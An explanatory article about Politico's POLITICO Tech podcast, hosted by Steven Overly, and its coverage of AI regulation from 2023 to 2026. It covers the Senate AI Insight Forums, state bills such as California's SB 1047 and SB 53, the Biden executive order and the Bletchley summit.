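# POLITICO Tech: Steven Overly's podcast and its coverage of AI regulation

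## What was POLITICO Tech, and who made it?

POLITICO Tech was a podcast about technology and politics, hosted by Steven Overly. Politico, a news organisation specialising in government and policy, published it from 2023 to the end of 2025. A typical episode was a 15- to 25-minute conversation with a member of Congress, a government official, a company executive, an advocate or one of Politico's own reporters. In 2024 Politico described the show as a "daily download on the disruption that technology is bringing to politics and policy", and listed AI first among its subjects, before the metaverse, disinformation and microchips.

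The show suited people who follow Washington day by day. On 13 September 2023, Politico released an interview with Microsoft president Brad Smith, who was due that day at the first AI Insight Forum. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine of these closed-door Senate meetings on AI between September and December. On 31 October, the guest was Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser who had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the day before.

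### From POLITICO Dispatch to a Thursday show

POLITICO Tech uses a podcast feed that first carried POLITICO Dispatch, which seems to have been a general news show. A feed is the file from which podcast apps collect new episodes, and a publisher can rename one and keep its subscribers. The first episode on this feed dates from 3 March 2020, according to the podcast directory Pod Engine. The app TuneIn still has the old name in the web address of its Politico page, and Apple's page for POLITICO Tech still has listeners' comments about a mayoral race in Boston and an election analyst one listener disliked.

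This is why directories list more than 1,000 episodes for POLITICO Tech. Play Podcasts lists 1,037, newest first, with 50 to a page. Its eighth page ends at 22 August 2023, so 400 episodes date from that day or later and 637 are older. Nearly all of the 637 must belong to Dispatch, because Overly had only recently started. The trade-news site Talking Biz News announced him as host on 1 August 2023. Adding three weeks of weekday episodes to the 400 gives an estimated total of about 415 for POLITICO Tech. Directories also differ on the size of the whole feed. Rephonic lists 1,057 episodes, and a 2025 list on Podm8 has 874.

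At first the show came out on weekdays. Between 5 September and 8 November 2023 it missed only one of 47 weekdays, the federal holiday on 9 October. Politico kept up that pace into the first week of March 2025. From 10 March it released episodes on Mondays and Thursdays, and it dropped the word "daily" from the show's description. By June the show came out only on Thursdays.

Episodes grew a little longer as they became less frequent. The median length was 18 minutes for the 50 episodes from late August to early November 2023, and 22 minutes for the 25 that Politico released between 12 June and 18 December 2025. The longest of those 25 lasted 41 minutes and featured Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

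### Steven Overly

Overly came to the podcast from business reporting. According to Roush (2023), in *Overly to host “Politico Tech” podcast*, he studied business journalism at Columbia University on a Knight-Bagehot fellowship and worked at The Washington Post, mostly for its Capital Business section. There he covered technology, biotechnology and venture capital around Washington, including the rapid rise and decline of LivingSocial, a local company that sold discount vouchers online.

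Overly joined Politico in May 2017, when Washington had begun to investigate the technology industry after the 2016 election. He covered privacy, disinformation, competition and online safety, as well as the industry's lobbying on these issues. In early 2021 he moved to international trade. The podcast drew on both beats, discussing export controls on microchips as well as bills in Congress.

In April 2025 Overly took a second job as editorial director of POLITICO Live. *Politico taps Overly as editorial director of Politico Live* (Roush, 2025) printed a staff memo from Annie Allen, the executive producer of Politico's events division. Overly would shape the editorial content of every POLITICO Live event in North America and continue hosting the podcast "for the time being". Allen credited him as host and producer of all 381 episodes to that point, although his colleague Mohar Chatterjee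 had conducted at least one interview, in September 2023. Overly still held both jobs that autumn, when EqualAI's *AI Literacy Series Ep. 13* introduced him with both titles. By the second half of 2025 the producer was Nirmal Mulaikal, who also co-hosted Politico's energy podcast.

The two jobs overlapped. Overly had recorded interviews on stage at Politico's own events, at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas, at the 2024 Democratic convention and at the British embassy in Washington. Allen wrote that Overly was keen to expand the live journalism business, and she listed senators, administration officials and chief executives among those who had appeared on its stages. He interviewed the same kinds of people for the podcast. An interviewer in that position has some reason to stay on good terms with his guests, so listeners have reason to listen for soft questions, although this is not evidence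 that he asked any.

The circle was also small enough that Overly and Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI governance, appeared on each other's podcasts. She interviewed him for hers in autumn 2025, and on 30 October she was the guest on his.

### The change to Decoded

The last episode in the old format came out on 18 December 2025. It was an interview with Scott Kupor, the director of the federal government's personnel office, and in June 2026 it was still the newest Politico episode on the feed.

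Brooker (2026), in *Why audio and video is ‘big part’ of Politico growth strategy*, reported in February that Politico still had ten podcasts and wanted more, shortly after it had cut its staff by 3%. The growth was in Playbook, a family of morning newsletters and podcasts about politics. Brooker named six of the ten shows, but not POLITICO Tech. Politico seems not to have publicly announced that the show had ended.

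The replacement, Decoded, launched in September. *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* (Roush, 2026) reported that it is much larger than a podcast. It draws on nearly 50 journalists in cities including Washington, Sacramento, London and Brussels, and has had a daily newsletter since 5 October. It also includes conferences, with one in Washington and one in San Francisco planned for its first autumn. The Decoded Podcast now uses the old POLITICO Tech feed, so existing subscribers receive it automatically.

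Some of the people carried over. Brendan Bordelon, one of the Decoded newsletter's four writers, had joined Overly on POLITICO Tech at least five times as a reporter. An episode from 15 October 2026 is titled "Microsoft's president warns the White House". *Microsoft’s Brad Smith pushes back on Vice President JD Vance’s visa fraud* (Bishop, 2026), published the same day, covers an interview Smith gave Politico about a government block on Microsoft's sponsorship of foreign workers. The episode probably features that interview, three years after Smith's appearance on the morning of the Senate forum.

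There is no firm evidence of who hosts the new show, whether Overly or someone else. Pod Engine still lists Overly as host, but its entry also keeps the title POLITICO Tech above a description of The Decoded Podcast, so his name is probably a leftover. Roush's report of the launch lists editors and newsletter authors but no podcast host.

### Fifty episodes, counted

The 50 episodes of POLITICO Tech from 22 August to 8 November 2023 give a rough idea of how much of the podcast was about AI and who got to talk about it. They span the first Senate forum, the Biden executive order and the Bletchley summit, an international meeting on AI safety that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November.

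An episode counts as mainly about AI if its title or the short description Politico published with it presents AI as the main subject. By this rule, 25 of the 50 episodes were mainly about AI. Each episode counts once, under the guest's role at the time. Government ministers count as officials even if they also sit in a parliament, and former officials count as advocates or academics.

Another seven episodes are borderline. In two of them, reporters previewed the autumn agendas of the Senate and the House, with AI as one item among several. Two more were about self-driving cars in California and facial recognition in New Orleans. The other three had government officials as guests: a Commerce Department official on chip exports, the American ambassador for digital policy, and Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister, on Britain's hopes of rivalling Silicon Valley.

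| Kind of guest | Mainly about AI | With borderline episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 7 | 7 |
| Official | 5 | 8 |
| Advocate or academic | 5 | 5 |
| Lawmaker | 4 | 4 |
| Politico reporter | 2 | 6 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 32 |

Companies were the largest single group on the strict count. Their guests came from Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM, Inflection AI, Hugging Face and PepsiCo, all of which except PepsiCo build or distribute AI systems. They had 29% of the running time, almost exactly their share of the episodes. But officials and lawmakers together outnumbered them nine to seven. The companies' lead over officials alone disappears if the count includes the borderline episodes. It also disappears if Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Karen Kornbluh, who had left government, count as officials, which would make it seven each.

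Under any of these rules, most of the people Overly interviewed about AI either made policy or worked for companies that the policy would affect. A smaller share came from outside both groups, including the president of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. The two guests classed as "other" were a comedy writer and a high-school principal.

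A guest's employer is a poor guide to the guest's opinions, though. The table lists Mustafa Suleyman as a company executive because he ran Inflection AI, but he came on to propose steps against the most destructive threats from AI. It lists the AFL-CIO's Amanda Ballantyne as an advocate, but her episode was about how AI could benefit workers under the right conditions. So the table cannot show how much time went to alarm and how much to reassurance. It also cannot show whom Politico invited but failed to get, which matters for any claim that the show favoured one side.

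Eleven weeks in a busy autumn are also a small sample of more than two years of episodes, but later episodes suggest that they don't exaggerate the place of AI in the show. By the same rule, 16 of the 25 episodes between 12 June and 18 December 2025 were mainly about AI, including one repeat. The guests had changed more than the subject. Only one of those 16 episodes had a serving company executive, Aaron Levie of the software firm Box, and none had a sitting member of Congress. Companies may therefore have been prominent in autumn 2023 because Congress was then calling executives in to ask what rules they wanted.

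### What survives in writing

Almost everything freely available in writing about these conversations is in the episode notes, which are short. Politico's *What Microsoft’s Brad Smith wants from Schumer on AI* consists of two sentences, used as both the summary and the notes. They state that Smith wanted Congress to impose new rules on AI and thought other companies should support them, but not what the rules were. The note on Suleyman's interview mentions ten steps and lists none of them. Politico wrote these texts to get people to listen, so they usually leave out the best part of the answer.

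It can also be unclear whose words a note uses. In the note for the NAACP episode, Politico wrote that Derrick Johnson would explain why Washington must make technology companies put people over profits. There are no quotation marks, so readers can't tell whether the phrase was Johnson's or a producer's. A note can also omit the details of a mistake in the audio. Politico corrected its episode of 11 December 2025, on the fight over state AI laws, because it had mischaracterised the policy position of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Politico acknowledges the correction in the note but doesn't include either version of the firm's position.

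Pod Engine sells access to transcripts of 370 of the feed's 1,053 episodes. Speech-recognition software seems to have produced them. A free excerpt from October 2026, about the political donations of AI executives, misspells what must be the surname of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in two different ways within a few sentences. Anyone quoting from such a transcript would need to check it against the recording.

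The notes show who came on, when, for how long and on what subject. They rarely show whether Overly pressed a guest, or what the guest conceded when he did. The closest substitute for the substance of a guest's argument is what the guest published or told Congress in the same weeks. This substitute is imperfect because people prepare written testimony with lawyers and colleagues, and may be franker or vaguer in a 20-minute conversation.

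## How did the show follow the attempt to write AI rules in Congress and the states?

When Overly started as host in August 2023, the Senate was preparing a new attempt to write AI law, and the show followed it for most of its first year. In June, Chuck Schumer had announced a set of policy objectives called the SAFE Innovation Framework. He argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for a technology he expected to change so much so quickly. Another reason for a different approach, according to the law firm Orrick in *Senators release roadmap for federal AI policy* (2024), is that AI falls under no single Senate committee. So Schumer hosted nine AI Insight Forums with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich.

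Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, recorded the subjects and guests for the news site Tech Policy Press.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | AI in general | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
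| 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

More than 65 senators came to the first forum. The guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups. Senators could listen but not ask questions. When Schumer asked the guests whether government should regulate AI, they all raised their hands, but some wanted Congress to create a new agency and others wanted to leave the job to existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

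Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law, and asked why even reporters had to stay outside. Schumer argued that the forums would "supercharge" the committees' work and build consensus. His argument answers part of her objection, because the committees would still have to write the bills, but it doesn't explain why the press couldn't listen.

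The complaint that companies dominated was fair for the first forum, where about 60% of the guests came from well-known technology firms. It was less fair for the next five, where industry had a little over a third of the places, compared with 44 of 108 across all six. The last forum leaned towards industry again, and Miller counted two civil society groups and one union to balance the many technology and defence companies.

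Guest lists also show only roughly who got heard. At the fourth forum, 16 people shared two hours. Several told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of that time, while Dominique Harrison, who wanted to say more about discrimination in banking, never got a second turn. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked everyone to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with money at stake.

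Because the meetings were closed, guests' accounts were one of the few ways to learn what happened in them. Miller points to POLITICO Tech for one such account, by Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the industry. At least six others who briefed senators at the forums appeared on the show at some point, including Smith, the NAACP's Derrick Johnson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House.

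### Big bill, small bills or no bill

Before the forums began, Young did not expect sweeping AI legislation, according to the note for POLITICO's *One GOP senator's case against a big AI bill* (2023), released on 3 August. He thought the solution to bias, national security and even "doomsday scenarios" lay outside Congress, though the note doesn't specify who should act instead. By the end of November he was more encouraged, and told an Axios event that he had heard less disagreement about the government's role than he had expected. He still thought labour issues would cause trouble. At the forum that followed, the actors' union asked for a federal right to one's own voice and likeness, but the film studios' lobby would not yet support the draft bill to create one.

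Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, also wanted Congress to aim lower, but he still wanted it to legislate. He had seen technology bills fail repeatedly, and his advice, according to Politico's summary of his 28 September episode, was to "be less ambitious". A narrow bill does give opponents less to object to, but narrow bills were struggling too. Senator Amy Klobuchar had one bill to require labels on political adverts with AI-generated images and another to ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates. In November she said the second still needed more sponsors before a committee would take it up. Neither became law in that Congress.

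The two House Democrats on the show that autumn took other approaches. Ted Lieu has a background in computer science, yet in POLITICO's *Rep. Ted Lieu on what he wants to see from Congress* he argued that lawmakers don't need technical expertise to regulate AI. If he was right, they didn't need nine seminars before starting, though Lieu may have thought the seminars useful anyway. Yvette Clarke focused on the human bias that ends up in AI systems. She had reintroduced bills on it, including the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the effects of automated systems that make important decisions about people. In its note on her interview, Politico questioned whether the bills would get any further than before.

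Brad Smith, who came on the show on the morning of the first forum, wanted more from Congress than Young or Warner did. In May he had set out a five-point plan in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* and presented it on his own podcast, Tools and Weapons. He asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and for a new government agency to license the most capable models.

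A week later Clem Delangue argued nearly the opposite case on the same show. He runs Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models that others can download and modify. Delangue called such open models safe, and necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. His interests conflict with Smith's because a company that runs a model on its own servers can accept a licence and monitor its customers, while a licence is much harder to apply to a model that thousands of strangers have copied. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, who attended the sixth forum, suspected that some large AI companies were using fear of future risks to attack open models, possibly out of self-interest.

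Overly raised a similar suspicion the following May with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was in Washington to push for AI safety tests and product standards. In its note, Politico asked whether such rules would "ultimately help established companies like his". That is a hard question for an executive, and it is better evidence of how Overly handled company guests than the jobs they held.

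### The Senate roadmap

In late November 2023, Schumer promised AI legislation within "months". After the final forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. On 15 May 2024, the four senators published the Senate AI roadmap, a 31-page report for those committees.

The roadmap's best-known figure was $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, which Brookings describes as a target for 2026 in *What to make of the new AI roadmap*. The senators also wanted a national data privacy law, transparency requirements and protection against discriminatory uses of AI. They recommended training for workers and tighter control over what foreign adversaries could buy. The law firm Mintz judged in its summary the next day, *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), that a comprehensive AI law was still unlikely in that Congress.

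The funding that the four senators recommended in the roadmap was also uncertain, because Congress had not yet provided research money it had already voted to support. Two days before the roadmap came out, Overly interviewed Sethuraman Panchanathan, the director of the National Science Foundation. The CHIPS and Science Act had authorized an extra $81 billion for his agency over five years, but he was still trying to persuade lawmakers to provide it. He was funding AI projects from a shrinking budget and private donations.

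The show gave the roadmap three episodes in four working days. The first was with Reggie Babin, who was Schumer's chief counsel until 2022 and then became a lobbyist at the law firm Akin. Akin's *Reggie Babin Discusses AI Roadmap with POLITICO Tech and Washington Post* (2024) includes one sentence from the interview, in which Babin said the most important thing was that Senate committees now knew the majority leader's priorities. He told The Washington Post that the aim had been to satisfy the 80% of stakeholders in the middle. This modest defence treats the roadmap as a signal to colleagues, and it comes from someone whose clients want to know what the Senate will do.

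Young appeared on the show two days later. Politico called the roadmap "about as close to bipartisanship as Washington gets these days", but divisions were already appearing as lawmakers turned to actual bills.

On 20 May Venkatasubramanian called the result a disappointment. He had seemed fairly hopeful as a guest at the second forum, and told Miller afterwards that even business guests wanted "rules of the road". Now he thought the senators had favoured the technology industry and failed to address risks such as bias and deception. The second criticism is too strong if it means that the senators ignored bias altogether, since the roadmap does mention discrimination. It is more convincing as a complaint about emphasis, because the senators put a figure on research spending but left committees to work out protection from biased systems later.

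The committees did not produce a general AI law. By September, Overly was telling listeners that Washington had passed no meaningful AI safety legislation of its own.

### Connecticut, Colorado and California

The show had already started to cover state legislation. On 27 March 2024 Mallory Culhane, who wrote one of Politico's technology newsletters, sat in for Overly and interviewed James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator. Maroney had helped pass the state's data privacy law in 2022 and was now sponsoring a broad technology bill, S.B. 2. Politico wrote in the episode note that "the state level is really where the tech action is at right now."

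Many of the state bills dealt with everyday decisions, such as who gets a job or a flat, rather than with catastrophes. On 30 April, Grace Gedye of the consumer organisation Consumer Reports discussed loopholes in these bills on the show. One issue was whether a company must tell people that it uses AI to make such decisions. If it doesn't have to, a rejected applicant may never know that there is anything to challenge.

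In the episode of 16 May, Culhane and Overly described heavy lobbying by the technology industry over the bills in Connecticut and Colorado. Connecticut's governor had threatened a veto, and the bill died without a vote in the state's House. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was also under pressure to veto his state's bill, but he signed it on 17 May. The law requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026.

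The show's episode about California's SB 1047 is the best documented of the whole series. *Newsom's AI dilemma* (2024), released on 6 September, featured Jeremy White, a reporter who covered California politics. A week later, another podcast, Best of the Left, reused several minutes of it in *#1655 A Pivotal Moment for Big Tech, Both Old and New* (2024) and published a rough transcript, so readers can see what Overly asked and what White answered in that excerpt.

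The transcript also includes a description of SB 1047 by 80,000 Hours, a podcast sympathetic to the bill. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and to versions of such models that another developer had spent at least $10 million adapting. No model was that expensive in August 2024. Developers would have had to test for "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut down every copy under their control, and undergo a yearly audit. The state's attorney general could have sought fines if a developer broke these rules and critical harm followed.

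White told Overly that the main dispute was over when companies should face penalties. Technology companies wanted the state to punish them only if a model did harm. Supporters of the bill replied that nobody would wait for a Chernobyl before regulating nuclear power. For the harms in the bill, the supporters have the better argument, because a fine after the event works when a company can pay for the damage, and no company can pay for mass casualties. The companies' objection makes more sense if such disasters are very unlikely, because the companies would then pay for prevention with little benefit.

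Overly asked about the opposition from Washington, where Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, Democrats from in and around Silicon Valley, had come out against the bill. Lofgren had told White that AI safety was a matter of national security and that Congress should act first. State lawmakers told him they had acted because Congress clearly wasn't going to. White added that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, was expected to run for Pelosi's seat one day, and that some people thought she opposed the bill to help her daughter succeed her.

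White thought a veto was more likely than a signature. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio came on the show later that month to urge Governor Gavin Newsom to sign, according to POLITICO's *The AI pioneer with a warning for Gov. Gavin Newsom*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Dynamist's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024) quotes Newsom's objection that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large models. Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

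White had also predicted that Wiener would try again after a veto. Wiener did, and Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, in 2025 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025, in *Scaling Laws*). SB 53 is less demanding than SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

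White had wondered whether a veto would push Washington to act. The following spring, on 22 May 2025, the House narrowly passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing new AI rules for ten years. Overly discussed it that day with Sam Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In the note, Politico listed industry among the provision's supporters, and state attorneys general and "AI safety hawks" among its opponents. Even some people who disliked technology regulation thought the moratorium was too broad and too long.

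There is a reasonable case for one national rule, because a developer releases the same model in every state and 50 sets of requirements could be expensive, especially for small firms. But the House bill would have removed the states' protections without setting a national rule to replace them, when Congress had just spent two years failing to agree on a federal law. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the provision out, a result that Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) discussed the next day as an "overwhelming defeat".

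On 24 July Overly covered Trump's AI Action Plan, in which the administration again tried to discourage state regulation. In October he asked Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, about California's new safety law and the risk of overregulation. In December Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws, and Overly discussed it on the 11th with Brendan Bordelon and Gabby Miller, who seems to be the reporter who had tracked the Senate forums.

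Politico issued a correction to that episode about the position of Andreessen Horowitz, which has large investments in AI. Such errors matter because a company that opposes state AI laws may want no rules at all or a single set from Congress, which would lead to very different outcomes. In its own publications that year, the firm argued that Congress should govern how developers build models and that states should punish harmful uses. It is unclear whether the episode blurred the difference between opposing all rules and wanting federal ones.

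Trump signed the order the same day. A president can't repeal state laws by himself, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. California's SB 53 still took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a general AI law nor a moratorium, so the states have written most of the binding rules specific to advanced AI.

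### Brad Smith, three years later

Smith's requests to Washington have changed less than the politics have. In July 2026 he complained to Fortune that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, 2026). He added that businesses can't plan without rules (The Next Web, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith*, 2026).

His October 2026 interview on the Decoded podcast was probably mainly about foreign workers, so his BBC interview that same week is a better guide to what he now wants on AI. He told the BBC that AI faces fewer safety rules than milk or a washing machine, and he called for global regulation. In *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, Revell (2026) reported that he wanted developers to have an emergency brake and to report incidents. In a Romanian report on the interview, *Avertisment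 de la vârful Microsoft, care cere un „kill switch”*, Jucan (2026) wrote that he also wanted independent evaluators to check the most advanced models.

Smith's 2023 plan already included a brake for AI that runs things like power grids. By 2026 he was asking for one at the companies that develop the models. In 2023 he took his case to Schumer and the Senate, but in 2026 he wanted Britain to lead (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). He may have said this only because his interviewer was British, but after three years without a federal law he had little reason to expect one soon.

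Nathan Calvin, whose organisation helped draft SB 1047, offered a more sceptical reading of such appeals in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said companies that ask for regulation often want the government to require what they already do, and to let them certify it themselves. Smith's call for independent evaluators goes further than that, but how much further depends on who would choose the evaluators and whether they could stop a release.

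## How did it cover the Bletchley summit and the rivalry to lead on AI?

In autumn 2023, while the Senate held its closed forums, Britain was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety. British ministers and officials came on POLITICO Tech four times in eight weeks to promote the summit or British technology policy, starting with Jeremy Hunt on 20 September.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, followed on 17 October. In its note, Politico called the summit the "cornerstone" of a British effort to be at the forefront of the global conversation about AI. Two days later the show released an interview with Emran Mian, a senior civil servant in her department, which Overly had recorded live at a gathering at the British ambassador's residence in Washington. Politico described the gathering as part of a "promotional blitz" in its note for *What's behind the U.K.'s AI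 blitz* (2023).

Neither note explains what Britain wanted from the summit. The government had published five objectives in September, and its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) repeats them. It wanted countries to agree on the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and on a process for working together. It also wanted to discuss what developers should do about safety, find research that countries could share, and show how safe AI could be used for good.

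On 24 October, in POLITICO's *Google DeepMind talks AI risks* (2023), Overly spoke with Tom Lue, general counsel of Google's London AI laboratory, DeepMind, about how to assess the risks of AI and who should be responsible for addressing them. The episode note doesn't include his answers, but three days later DeepMind and six other developers published their safety policies. At the summit, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a "collective effort" by governments, industry and civil society to develop safety tests, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). His proposal covers who should develop the tests, but not who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

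### The Biden executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit. Overly discussed it with Ben Buchanan the next day. Their episode lasted 11 minutes, the shortest of the 50 from that autumn, although the order fills 36 pages of the government's official journal. Politico wrote that the order was meant to tell Washington, Silicon Valley and the world that the United States would both create and regulate AI.

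Most of the eight principles in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) cover issues closer to daily life than frontier models, including workers' rights, discrimination, consumer protection and privacy. One is about the government's own use of AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights, had discussed on the show on 18 October how the order should direct federal agencies that buy and use AI. Biden cited the AI Bill of Rights in the order as one of the steps he was building on.

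The order's best-known rule required companies training very large models to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or find dangerous uses for it. Biden based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence.

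The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs take longer because chips don't work at their theoretical maximum.

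These numbers were a stopgap until the Commerce Department set its own. A threshold based on computing power is useful because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But it only measures the size of a training run, so the rule might not cover a smaller model with dangerous abilities. The order was also much weaker than the licences Brad Smith had asked for, because a company above the threshold had to report its tests but didn't need permission to release the model.

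### What countries agreed at Bletchley

On the first day of the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined a year later. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own "risk-based policies", support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

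The word "respective" left each country free to choose its own rules, or to have very few. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, the think tank CSIS called the declaration a "statement of intent", which seems about right. Still, there was some value in having American and Chinese ministers accept the same description of the danger.

A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies set out the plan for testing models on the second day. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, called it a "historic agreement" and said companies should no longer "mark their own homework". According to his government's summary of the summit, the participants had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

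The agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in making sure that outside experts evaluate models, and planned to invest in their own testing "depending on their circumstances". They would share results where it was safe. No company promised to hold back a model that failed a test, and developers remained responsible for designing and running their own tests.

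Participants put off the more demanding ideas until later summits. Some had suggested turning voluntary commitments into law. Another idea was for governments to presume a model dangerous until its developer showed otherwise, at least above a certain level of capability. That would have shifted the burden of proof to developers, a difficult change for ten companies and eleven governments or blocs to agree on in two days.

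The summit's most practical result was a new kind of public body. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would test models and do research, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. The countries at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on the risks of AI, led by Yoshua Bengio.

Two earlier guests discussed stronger alternatives. Dragos Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's leaders on AI law, came on 2 October, when EU officials hoped to finish negotiating binding rules by the end of the year. He had advice for Congress, but the episode note doesn't include it. The EU reached a political agreement that December, so Europe soon had a law that regulators could enforce, which the Bletchley summit had not produced. A fortnight before Tudorache's appearance, Overly had talked with Clothilde Goujard, a Politico reporter, about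 how strictly the EU would enforce its other technology laws.

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador, appeared on the podcast on 26 September, just after world leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly. She argued that a new global body should be part of the solution. At Bletchley, governments instead chose to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". That was quicker, but there were already many such efforts, including a UN advisory body, the OECD, the G7 and a planned Council of Europe treaty, and none of them could inspect a company's models.

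### Was it America against Britain?

On 2 November Overly and Eugene Daniels, a co-author of Politico's Playbook newsletter, discussed the "political jockeying to be the world's AI leader". The episode was titled *In the battle for AI leadership* and subtitled "U.S. vs. U.K.?" The trade publication Global Government Forum framed the issue similarly in *Governments set out plan to ensure AI safety* (2023), with a headline about an American "bid to lead standards".

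Some evidence supports this reading. Biden wrote in his executive order that the United States should "lead" on AI safeguards and in global conversations about them, and he signed it just before Sunak's summit began. Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London that week urging more attention to the risks AI already posed, while Sunak wanted to talk mainly about frontier AI.

Anne Neuberger, a White House national security adviser, had already discussed the executive order on the show on 29 September, so Washington hadn't improvised it to upstage Sunak. The White House may still have chosen the order's date with the summit in mind.

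Cooperation was also in Britain's interest. Under the testing plan, each government took a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries", and eight of the ten companies involved were American. Britain could convene governments and build expertise in testing, but it needed American help to reach most of the models. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, promised in Sunak's press release that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". Donelan returned to the show within two weeks to explain how the countries would "join forces", according to the note for POLITICO's *Inside Michelle Donelan’s British tech invasion* (2023).

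The frame also leaves out China. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, signed the declaration, although some members of Sunak's party had criticised him for inviting China. The news site Rappler reported that China, one of the two countries most able to build frontier models, was absent on the second day and did not join the agreement to test them.

POLITICO Tech covered that rivalry in other episodes. On 23 October Overly interviewed Thea Rozman Kendler, the Commerce Department official behind limits released the week before on selling China the chips needed for advanced AI. Those limits affected who would lead on AI more directly than anything Britain and America were competing over.

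The coverage also left out the argument about what the summit was for. Connected by Data, a British group that wants the public to have more say over data and AI, helped organise an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The aim, according to the group's *Data Policy Digest*, was to give communities, civil society and workers a voice at the summit. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, was one of three civil society representatives at the table. She praised the testing commitments but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

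Governments acknowledged present harms in the declaration, which opened with AI's uses in housing, jobs, health and justice and mentioned bias and privacy. But their agenda for further work was about frontier risks, so the critics were right that present harms got lower priority. They also had a good case about the guest list, which gave civil society three seats and companies ten. Politico's notes from 17 October to 8 November don't list any critic of the summit as a guest to discuss it, though Overly or Daniels may have raised the criticism themselves.

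### From joint testing to a technology deal

Donelan returned once more on 2 April 2024, after Britain and the United States had signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety research and testing. In its note for the episode, *What a U.S.-UK AI alliance really means* (2024), POLITICO asked what the agreement would mean "in reality". Part of the answer came later that year, when the two countries' AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies gave them access voluntarily, as neither country had a law requiring it.

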